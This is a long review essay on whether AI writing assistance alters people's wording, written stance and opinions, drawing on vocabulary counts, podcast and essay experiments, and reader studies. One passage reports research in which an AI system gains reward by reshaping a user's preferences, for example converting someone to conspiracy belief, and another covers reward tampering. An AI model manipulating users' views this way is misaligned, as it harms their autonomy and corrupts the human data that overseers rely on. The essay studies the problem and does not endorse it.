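# Whether AI changes how people write or what they think, and which human data stay usable longer

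## Wording, written stance, stated attitudes and values

Many people now write email, coursework and online comments with software that suggests words, and many also ask chatbots personal or political questions. Researchers use the term AI-mediated communication for messages that an AI system modifies, extends or generates on someone's behalf, a definition that *Technohybridism* (2026) takes from earlier work. AI help might change only the wording of a text, or it might also change what the writer thinks. The difference matters to anyone who treats human writing and answers as evidence of what people want, especially developers who hope that AI systems can learn human values from them.

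### One post and one survey answer

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on co-writing, in which an assistant shows grey text that continues a person's sentence and the person can accept, edit or ignore it. For example, a woman who leans towards no might use the assistant to reply to an online discussion titled "Is social media good for society?" She does not know that whoever set up the assistant instructed it to argue that social media is good. Afterwards she answers a survey question on whether, overall, social media is good for society.

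The assistant could have changed her wording (vocabulary, phrasing and tone) without changing the position the text takes. Perhaps she would have typed "it keeps people in touch" but accepted "it fosters a sense of connection". A reader learns the same thing about her opinion from either phrase.

AI could have changed the written stance, which is the position that readers or raters judge the text to take. Jakesch and colleagues had people label the sentences of each post, then scored each sentence +1 if it favoured social media, −1 if it opposed it and 0 otherwise. A post of three favourable sentences and two critical ones averages 0.2, regardless of what its author believes.

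Her answer to the survey question is her stated attitude, which is the opinion a person reports when asked directly, usually on a survey scale. Her values underlie that answer. A value is a general and comparatively lasting standard that a person uses to judge many particular questions. If she cares a great deal about the welfare of the people close to her, that standard bears on her view of social media, and also on whether she thinks schools should ban phones or whether she should take a job in another city. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, makes the same distinction. Values hold across situations and people rank them by importance, while attitudes usually concern a specific action, object or situation. Schwartz (2022) writes that people rarely notice their values at work until a judgement brings two values they cherish into conflict.

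An attitude can therefore change while the value behind it stays the same. If the assistant persuades her that social media relieves loneliness, this new belief may lead her to switch from "no" to "yes" because she still cares about the same people.

Inferring values from opinions is also risky, and Schwartz warns that survey researchers often do it. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as a national goal may be a tolerant person, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Answers can also change with the economy. One well-known set of questions sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists". More people choose its item "fighting rising prices" when inflation is high, which a researcher could easily mistake for a shift in values.

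### How the levels come apart

The woman may have accepted the suggestions because she wanted to be done. If so, her post praises social media although she still thinks it does harm, and anyone who infers her opinion from the post will get it wrong.

A chatbot can also change what a person thinks without changing how she writes, which is harder to spot. Suppose she spends a winter discussing politics with a chatbot, comes to share its view on some question, and later writes a post about it without help. The wording is hers and the stance matches what she now thinks, so a reader would notice nothing odd. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, separate the two kinds of influence for a similar reason. They treat the spread of chatbot vocabulary as evidence of influence on expression, and reserve "delegation" for cases where a person adopts an AI system's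 recommendation or framing in a decision that matters, with little checking or thought.

Sometimes an AI model, rather than a person, answers a survey question. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) mentions people hired to label training data for AI models who hand the work to other AI models. Survey respondents can do the same, and the dataset then records the model's answer as the respondent's own attitude.

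### Two kinds of record

Text-level data are essays, posts, reviews, transcripts and other language from which researchers infer views. Web pages are the largest example. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) samples up to 100 posts and 100 comments a month from each of many Reddit communities. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) uses the abstracts of about 900,000 scientific preprints.

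Value-level data are survey answers, ratings, choices and moral judgements that record a view directly. For example, the European Social Survey includes a human values scale developed from Schwartz's proposal, and researchers combine its items into scores for ten basic values such as security, benevolence and self-direction. Value-level data also include preference rankings, such as those OpenAI (2022) used to train ChatGPT. The company sampled alternative versions of messages a model had written and had human trainers rank them. It then trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward.

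The term "value-level" is slightly misleading, because it covers not only the values scale but also a single opinion about social media and a trainer's preference for one chatbot answer over another. That preference may reflect only a taste for long answers. The line between value-level data and text is also blurred, because some researchers now have a model read a person's writing and estimate how that person would have scored on a questionnaire. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, regard such estimates as weak approximations that hold only in a particular context. These estimates look like survey scores, but any AI influence on the text carries over into them.

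### Contamination and staleness

Contamination is the part of a human record that comes from an AI system's influence or authorship. Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, compares clean data to steel from before 1945, which makers of sensitive radiation detectors salvage from old ships because later steel carries traces of nuclear fallout. The comparison is only partly apt, because old steel is still good, but an old opinion survey describes the people of its day, and people change. Staleness is the resulting error in an old record.

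A system that tracks what people approve of now, to avoid relying on stale data, can have an incentive to change what they approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this using a Markov decision process, a standard formal description of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. In the paper's version, the reward function represents what a person wants and can change over time, including through the AI system's own actions. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy content and would rate exposure to it at −100. Exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates more of it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, and has more than two steps, its best plan is to accept the first loss and convert him.

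The natural fix is to record Bob's preferences at the start and serve those. This works if nothing has already changed them. But if Bob is already a believer, perhaps because an earlier system converted him, the record holds a believer's preferences, and the best plan by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of outcome "reward lock-in".

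*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the example of a safer agent that is told to maximise the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, which nothing it does now can change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the condition more exactly, as a learning process whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Essays and surveys from 2015 resemble the envelope, since no future AI system can alter them. Those from 2025 are also fixed, but they resemble it only in part because many of the people behind them had already used earlier AI systems for years. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the resulting loop, in which models learn beliefs from people, reinforce them in conversation and then learn the reinforced beliefs as new human data.

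Relying on old envelopes has its own cost. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps a running estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$ and corrects it at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

Here $\lambda$ is the speed of learning. If the user's values drift steadily, the estimate eventually trails them by $1/\lambda$ steps' worth of drift, which is ten steps for $\lambda = 0.1$. With a fixed archive, $\lambda = 0$ and the gap grows for as long as the drift continues. The model also lets the assistant influence its user, whose values move a little towards $M$ at every step, so a stale estimate pulls people back towards what they used to think. These results come from mathematics and simulation, with no human subjects, but they show why freezing the human record at some clean date is not a complete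 answer.

### November 2022 as a dividing date

Most researchers would choose November 2022 as the date, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th of that month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) supports this choice for web pages, estimating that AI text was rare there before commercial language models arrived in late 2022 and early 2023.

ChatGPT adoption took time, so *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* leaves out December 2022. The Reddit study treats everything up to November 2022 as human writing and starts its comparison period only in January 2024. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) suggests a much earlier cutoff, before 2020, because GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was public by the end of 2019.

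Smart Compose, which proposes the rest of a sentence as the user types, came to Gmail in May 2018, according to Google's *Smart Compose comes to Pixel 3 and four new languages*. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reported that it saved users more than a billion characters of typing each week. The literature review in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) shows that research on AI help with email also goes back to 2018, and work on grammar correction to at least 2021. Even the sample conversations used to train ChatGPT's conversational style were partly shaped by AI, because OpenAI gave the human trainers model-written suggestions to help them compose.

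The right cutoff date for human data probably differs for wording, written stance, and stated attitudes and values. In 2018, a tool that completed "I hope this email finds" could change people's wording, but it had little scope to change their views on immigration. Text written after a cutoff isn't necessarily contaminated, since many people still wrote without AI in 2023. But they also read other people's AI-assisted messages, which may have influenced their writing because people tend to match the tone of those they talk to.

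### Effect size

In experiments, researchers usually report a shift as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. For example, if people who wrote with an assistant average 3.2 on a five-point scale, people who wrote alone average 3.0, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then *d* = (3.2 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the assisted group outscores a random person who wrote alone about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

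With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gap of 0.2 points would give *d* = 0.4. So *d* compares effects on written stance and stated attitude only relative to how much people differ on each measure. An average gap of 0.2 points can mean that everyone shifted slightly or that one person in ten shifted by two points, and these would affect data quality very differently.

### The case for slow data, and the doubt

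A person can pick up a new phrase in an afternoon, but Schwartz describes values as deeply rooted and as serving a person throughout life. Values may therefore change more slowly than style. If so, value-level data should stay usable longer than text-level data as evidence of what people want, and a developer could worry less about a values survey from 2024 going out of date than about blog posts from the same year.

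The hypothesis requires both that values change slowly and that the data record values, but many survey items record opinions that follow the news. It also conflates staleness with contamination. Slow drift in a value when people are left to themselves is good evidence about staleness, but it doesn't show how far a persuasive system in daily use could shift that value.

Value-level data may really last longer, or researchers may only be slower to notice when they have gone bad, because AI influence is harder to detect in a rating than in text. AI-written text often contains traces that a researcher can count, such as favourite words, but a "4" on a five-point scale looks the same whether the respondent chose it alone, chose it after months with a chatbot or let the chatbot fill in the form. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that models may shape behaviour before anyone records it as human,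 though they concede that the evidence for wholesale delegation of judgement is still uneven. Filtering out synthetic text and commissioning fresh human answers can keep a collection free of machine output, but neither makes the respondents independent of the models they have consulted. Mitchell and colleagues add that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one.

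## Counts of words in writing and speech since ChatGPT

Chatbots use some words, most famously "delve", much more often than people do, so researchers can look for chatbots' influence by counting those words in large collections of texts. They have done this with millions of scientific abstracts and, more recently, with podcasts, where speakers have less chance to copy what a chatbot wrote.

### Excess vocabulary

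In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) measured excess use of words the way epidemiologists measured excess deaths from Covid, by comparing the observed figure with the one expected from earlier years. They calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word, using 14.4 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to mid-2024. They then drew a straight line through the word's shares for 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024, skipping 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. The excess is the observed 2024 share minus the expected share.

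In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. If AI caused all of that excess, at least 4.5% of abstracts went through an AI system. The true share is probably higher, since many AI-edited abstracts don't contain "potential". Rare words have small excesses in percentage points but large ones relative to their expected frequency. For example, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected.

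Counting abstracts that contain any word from a group gives a higher minimum estimate of AI use than counting a single word. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 222 rarer words was 11.1 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", it was 11.0 points higher. Kobak and his co-authors concluded that AI had processed at least 10% of 2024 abstracts, and they later published a figure of 13.5%.

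Vocabulary changes every year, so they ran the same calculation on earlier years. Between 2013 and 2019, no word had an excess above one point. Covid produced large jumps, but almost entirely in words about the subject, such as "respiratory". The words that jumped in 2024 were nearly all style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. A new research topic is unlikely to explain why biomedical scientists used "showcasing" ten times as often as expected.

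### A worked example

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the method to the full text of 1.19 million papers. In their example, the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts that 33 out of 100 abstracts from December 2025 would contain the word "these", but 50 did, so AI helped with at least 17 of the 100.

That minimum is too low, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let $\beta$ be the share of abstracts written with AI help, $p_h$ the share of unassisted abstracts that contain the word, and $p_{AI}$ the share of assisted ones that do. The observed share $q$ is then a mixture:

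$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_h + \beta\,p_{AI} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{q-p_h}{p_{AI}-p_h}$$

Nobody knows $p_{AI}$, but it can't be more than 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible $\beta$:

$$\beta \ge \frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33} = \frac{0.17}{0.67} \approx 0.25$$

So AI helped with at least a quarter of the abstracts. If the group of words is well chosen, nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, so $p_{AI}$ is close to 1 and the minimum approaches the true share. If the group is too large, though, nearly every human text also contains one of the words, and the result becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues searched for the group that gave the highest reliable minimum and treated that minimum as an estimate of actual use.

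By that estimate, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 show signs of AI help. One edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count, so the 89% is not the share of text that AI wrote. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

In a test on simulated texts, the estimate's errors were below two points. But the simulated human writers never changed their vocabulary, so the test checked the arithmetic but couldn't show whether real people's word use had changed. Surveys offer some outside support. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

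Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, shows that the estimate depends heavily on how it is derived from the minimum. Lee adapted the method to 398,296 Korean abstracts running to August 2026. The verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, against an expected 5.3%, while plainer verbs such as *araboda* ("look into") fell to a quarter of the frequency expected from their trend. For years before ChatGPT, when the excess should be zero, the calculation for groups of words never gave an excess above 2.9 percentage points.

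| Texts and method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts, estimate (Holzwarth and colleagues) | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Full biomedical papers, estimate (Holzwarth and colleagues) | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Korean abstracts, minimum (Lee) | no signal | 7.8% | 20.6% | 33.0% (January to August 2026) |
| Korean abstracts, estimate by the biomedical method (Lee) | – | – | 41.9% | 72.1% (January to August 2026) |

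For the same 2026 abstracts, the minimum is 33% and the estimate is 72%. Changes in subject matter could account for part of the Korean excess. When Lee kept only words that three language models all classed as style, 14.7 of the 33 points remained. But comparing each 2026 abstract with the most similar older one from its own journal left the excess at 34.1 points, so subject matter is probably not the main cause.

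Other researchers measure $p_{AI}$ directly by having a chatbot write or revise texts and counting its words. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method at the level of whole collections, using 1,121,912 papers and preprints. The method's weakness is that its results depend on the model and instructions the researcher picks. For computer-science abstracts in early 2024, one such study estimated 18% and another 35%. I trust the direction and rough scale of all these figures more than any single percentage.

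### Pasted words and learned words

All of these calculations attribute the excess to AI systems, but some of it could come from people who have picked up the words and now use them unaided. Written texts alone can't settle this, though they contain hints, such as the use of *underscore*. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that the share of papers from the publisher MDPI containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), "underscore" was also the word that most often occurred alongside other AI-associated words in the same paper. The suggested explanation is that authors leave it in because it sounds right in academic prose.

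Lee found similar clustering. Among 2026 abstracts that contained a rising word, 7.3% also contained the older verb *salpyeoboda* ("examine"), compared with 12.7% of the others. Each text seems to have changed style as a whole. This pattern fits AI drafting better than it fits words spreading one at a time, but an author who had absorbed the entire style would also produce it.

### Podcasts

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* because someone who says "delve" in unrehearsed conversation has probably adopted the word, whereas a scientist can submit a paragraph containing it without ever saying it. The current version starts from 1.4 million English-language episodes, about a million hours of audio, published between January 2017 and April 2026. After screening out scripted speech,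 they kept 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

They treated the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can analyse almost as if they had. To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had changed in nearly the same way over the six years before the release.

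A comparison word is unsuitable if ChatGPT also affected its use. The researchers therefore had GPT models revise older human texts, scored each word by how much the revision raised or lowered its use, and chose comparison words only from those that scored near zero. They also excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the one under study, since people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less.

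In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis treating each of 100 comparison words as the affected word, and none showed as large a break. The share of episodes containing "delve" was a little over 30% above its control in education and business podcasts, 9% above in a sample across all categories, and slightly below in sports.

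Other words became more common along with "delve". Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 rose after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly, and the typical word peaked about 50% above its control. The rise disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with various false, earlier release dates, which counts against these words merely continuing an existing trend.

#### Could the speakers have been reading?

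Many podcasters read from scripts, which a chatbot may have written. Yakura and colleagues kept only episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech, using 399 episodes that people had rated by listening for hesitations, repetitions and corrections. The classifier agreed with human ratings about 90% of the time.

If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted after all, they could produce a 44% rise by themselves, but only if they contained "delve" 5.4 times as often as before. An increase that large is conceivable, given how much the word's use grew in scientific abstracts.

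The fall in "underscore" makes it less likely that other words rose because speakers were reading AI-written scripts aloud. "Underscore" is one of the strongest marks of AI writing, so any scripts left in the data should have made it more common too. But it became less common in the science and technology podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" rose and stayed up. Speakers appear to have picked up only some of the words that ChatGPT overuses, and I find that hard to explain by reading aloud.

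In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied a smaller set of conversational podcasts, totaling 22.1 million words. AI-associated words rose moderately after 2022, while their synonyms did not. However, "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly, and the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant. The "delve" result conflicts less with the larger study than it seems to, because the word rose by 47%, close to the larger study's figure, but appeared only roughly 30 times before and 50 times after.

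Anderson and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and chatbots may only have sped up the increase. The test with earlier dates partly addresses this objection, but no one has followed individual speakers over time and recorded how much AI text they read.

#### An experiment with cups and mugs

Yakura and colleagues also tested the effect on individuals. In a preregistered experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to use one word from each of several pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup", and randomly assigned which word each person encountered. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had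 noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

This is good evidence that a short chat can change which word comes to mind, but weaker evidence about lasting habits, because the test came minutes later and participants were describing pictures for a future player of the same game. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) analysed 1,319 ordinary conversations with GPT-4o and also found a shift towards the model's language, with users' pronoun habits gradually moving closer to the model's as the conversation went on.

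### Opinions behind the words

The podcast researchers counted words but didn't ask what the speakers believed, and a speaker who says "delve" more often may hold the same opinions as before. The researchers wonder whether ways of thinking could pass from chatbots to people in the same way, but they didn't test it.

In 2022, 79% of biomedical papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority contained at least one of the AI-associated words that Holzwarth and colleagues tracked, compared with 92% of papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the figures were 95% and 96%. Scientists in the two groups of countries now write more alike, but these figures don't show whether they agree more. Word counts also can't detect AI edits that change a text's meaning, or the falling diversity that other researchers have measured in chatbot logs.

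### Estimating contamination in a collection

People who want to use human text as data can estimate how much AI-contaminated wording a whole collection contains. A developer could learn, for example, that discussion sections contain more of it than methods sections, or 2025 papers more than 2023 papers, and choose or weight the data accordingly. The estimate doesn't identify which texts AI was used on. Tools that classify single documents are unreliable on edited text, and Lee notes that they are biased against people writing English as a second language.

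Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. The 2025 estimate was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the UK, but Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting a chatbot's odd words. A collection with few of these words may therefore still contain chatbot text that was carefully edited.

Marker words go out of date. When GPT-3.5 Turbo revised preprint abstracts, the odds of finding "delve" rose about 380-fold. With GPT-4o they rose 40-fold, and GPT-5 uses the word slightly less than people do. Writers have reacted too. "Delve" fell from about 22 to 15 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2024 and early 2025, after it became a well-known sign of AI. In podcasts it eventually dropped below its synthetic control. AI use grew over this period, so anyone still counting "delve" would wrongly conclude that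 contamination was receding.

Researchers can update the list of words that AI favors. Lee had five models write 1,437 abstracts and found that a Korean model released in late 2024 produced the same words that peaked in Korean journals that year. But extrapolating from word counts for 2018 to 2022 becomes a less reliable way to estimate how people would be writing without AI as time passes, whether in 2026 or later. This method can't be used for a forum that opened in 2024, because it has no posts from before ChatGPT.

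The estimate is also less accurate because some people learn AI's words and use them in their own unaided writing, which then counts as AI-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues believe this effect is small compared with direct editing, and the podcast data support this view. "Delves" reached 28 times its expected frequency in abstracts, while "delve" rose by less than 50% in conversation. For now, transcripts of unscripted talk probably contain much less AI-influenced wording than papers from the same year.

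## Experiments on AI editing and the stance of the text

Researchers have tested whether AI help changes the position a text takes by comparing AI-assisted texts with essays by people who had no AI, revisions the author made alone, and paragraphs the same person wrote a few minutes earlier. AI help often changed the written stance, though not always in the same direction. The main experiments did not measure writers' opinions both before and after.

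### Essays about money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 55 people to a writing page with a built-in chatbot, GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. The other 45 wrote without AI. Among those with the chatbot, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

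A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without AI. If 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, for instance, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

The result is weaker because participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot. Random assignment makes the 55 people with a chatbot comparable to the 45 without, but the 27 heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Someone with no firm view on money might be more willing to let the chatbot write the essay, and might also have written a neutral one alone. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would avoid this problem but dilute any effect.

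The published transcripts show that an essay's neutral stance can come from the user or from the chatbot. One heavy user asked for an introduction with the thesis that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. Another asked for an "objective" opening, then a more "subjective" passage, then a paragraph combining them, and finally told the chatbot to reach a conclusion without saying which. The chatbot wrote that the relationship between money and happiness is "multifaceted".

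Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-generated essays don't convey what their users think. The study can't establish this, because the questionnaire before the essay asked people about their writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not their views on money and happiness. After writing, heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, though both groups were about equally satisfied. These ratings don't show that the essays misstated anyone's opinion, because an essay can state a person's opinion correctly in the wrong voice.

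### Edits to essays from 2021

Many people write a draft themselves and only ask AI to improve it. To study this, Abdulhai and colleagues used an existing collection of essays that 86 university students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had received comments from a human expert and revised their own drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) with five different instructions: revise the essay generally, edit it minimally, revise it for grammar, complete it, or expand it. The students' own revisions show how they used the same comments without AI.

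The researchers measured changes in meaning with text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list is a point in space, so revising an essay moves it to another point. To plot these movements, the researchers kept only the two dimensions along which the essays varied most. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area of the plot that held no human essays.

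A large shift in a text's embedding doesn't necessarily mean its stance changed, since an embedding also reflects topic, level of detail and tone. The models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added many adjectives, so some of the shift probably reflects a more formal style. Embeddings can also miss a change in stance. "The benefits outweigh the risks" and "the risks outweigh the benefits" contain the same words, so an embedding model may place them close together.

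One of the grammar edits contains almost exactly this reversal. A student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars don't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. When Claude Haiku revised the passage for grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the advantages, but that America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit also removed "perhaps" and turned the student's doubt into a question of timing.

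It is less clear how often a request for grammar corrections does this. In the main analysis, every instruction came with the expert's comments, which could concern claims, evidence and reasoning. A comment about a weak argument could lead a model to change the argument even when the instruction was to fix the grammar. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays much less. Measured with one embedding model, the shift from GPT-5 mini's grammar edits fell from 0.042 with comments to 0.013 without them. Measured with another, its grammar edits without comments produced a shift of 0.051, compared with 0.240 for "minimal" edits and 0.361 for expansions.

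The instruction for minimal edits also allowed more than minimal edits. It was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits little besides length. So there is strong evidence that AI rewriting changes essays but weaker evidence that AI proofreading does, and the prompts probably account for much of the difference.

Students sometimes changed their own stance too. One student's draft opened with an accident on a roommate's birthday, weighed both sides, and ended by saying she was wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. In her own revision, she added a clear thesis that society should not popularise them, citing inattentive passengers, lost jobs and bad weather. GPT-5 mini's general revision supported developing the cars and introducing them carefully, but kept her refusal to buy one. Both versions are more definite than the draft, but they take different sides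 on policy. A researcher with only the AI version would classify this student as a cautious supporter.

Abdulhai and colleagues say the models' revisions drifted towards support for self-driving cars. They base this on reading examples and don't report how many of the 86 essays changed sides.

### Peer reviews

Peer reviews have greater consequences than student essays because they help decide whether a conference accepts a paper. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference where a commercial detector had classed 21% of reviews as AI-generated. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as fully human and one classed as fully AI-generated, so differences in paper quality can't explain differences between the two sets of reviews.

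The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 4.13 for the human ones. The researchers call this gap a full point in their abstract, but it is 0.3 points. The reasons for the scores differed more. GPT-4o labelled up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review. By those labels, about 14% of human reviews listed clarity as a weakness, compared with about 6% of AI-generated ones. AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to praise a paper's reproducibility, meaning how easily others could repeat the work.

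Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so those who did may already have been more lenient or more rushed. A reviewer could also have chosen the score personally and asked a chatbot only to justify it. The score would then still reflect the reviewer's judgement, even if the listed strengths and weaknesses mostly reflected how the chatbot tends to write reviews.

### How readers judged 1,501 writers

Embeddings and AI judges can't show whether human readers notice any change. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 1,501 UK adults and gave each three political propositions. For each proposition, writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT was given either the rating, the bullet points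 or the paragraph and wrote its own paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion.

A separate group of 10,017 people then read the 10,008 paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. Each paragraph got about ten readers, who rated the text and its author on 29 attributes. The main analysis left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, since few people would send those.

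When writers used AI, readers saw them as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, and found their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. Readers also saw them as more optimistic, less angry and better educated. These changes made readers' impressions less accurate when compared with what writers had reported about themselves.

Writers also seemed more alike when they used AI. On 22 of the 29 attributes, ratings varied less across AI-assisted paragraphs than across unaided ones. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers whose unaided paragraphs seemed very unsure gained about 18 points, while those who seemed very confident gained fewer than three. Some of that difference may be chance, because a paragraph that drew unusually harsh readers would tend to have a higher-rated AI-assisted counterpart even if AI had no effect, but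 the narrower spread is a separate measurement.

People can sound equally sure and well informed without appearing to hold the same opinion. If people on both sides of an issue seem more extreme, the two sides look further apart.

In a later experiment with 7,996 new readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' own ratings 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points where AI had most changed impressions of the writer, but was not clear where it had changed them little. A text can therefore change its readers' opinions even if its writer's opinion stays the same.

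### Neutral essays and extreme impressions

AI help was associated with more neutral essays in the American experiment and with more extreme impressions in the British one. The two experiments differed in nearly every way that could matter.

| | Money and happiness (Abdulhai and colleagues) | UK politics (Röttger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open question | Give an opinion on a specific proposal |
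| What the model received | Whatever the user typed, sometimes with no position | The writer's rating, bullet points or paragraph |
| Comparison | Heavy users against other people without AI | Each writer's AI-assisted text against their own |
| Measure | GPT-4o sorts essays into for, against and neutral | People rate the stance from 0 to 100 |

The simplest explanation is a difference in what the model was given. Someone who asks for an essay on whether money leads to happiness hasn't told the model which side to argue, and "up to a point" is a common answer. But a writer who rates a proposal 70 out of 100 has picked a side. If the model then argues fluently for that side and leaves out the writer's doubts, readers may think the writer's rating is 80.

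Some of the British results fit this explanation. The model changed readers' impressions of the writer less when it had more of the writer's own text. Averaged over 20 attributes rated on 100-point scales, impressions changed by about 10 points when the model had only a rating or bullet points, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one. The increase in extremity was largest with bullet points, which give reasons for a position but leave out most of the writer's hesitation about it.

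Whether AI help appears to make texts more neutral or more extreme can also depend on the measure. Suppose four people have stances of 40, 45, 65 and 70 on a scale with a midpoint of 50, and AI help turns these into 50, 50, 80 and 85. The number of neutral texts rises from zero to two, but the average distance from the midpoint also rises, from 12.5 to 16.25.

The self-driving car essays fit the pattern less well. The models were given complete drafts that stated a position, but some of their revisions were more hedged. One student had concluded that the cars would be more of a hindrance than a help to society. GPT-5 mini's "minimal" revision ended by calling them a serious trade-off, although it still recommended improving ordinary cars first. Models may treat a new technology differently from a government policy, or the expert's comments may have called for more balance. Testing the same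 question in both designs would be the direct way to find out, but nobody has done this yet. For now, researchers can't correct AI-assisted texts by subtracting a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error seems to depend on the task.

### Variety of style and variety of content

Essays can become more alike because people describe different things in the same way or because they describe the same things. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) provides evidence on both. The experiment randomly assigned 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write with or without short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

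The researchers compared pairs of Indian and American texts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

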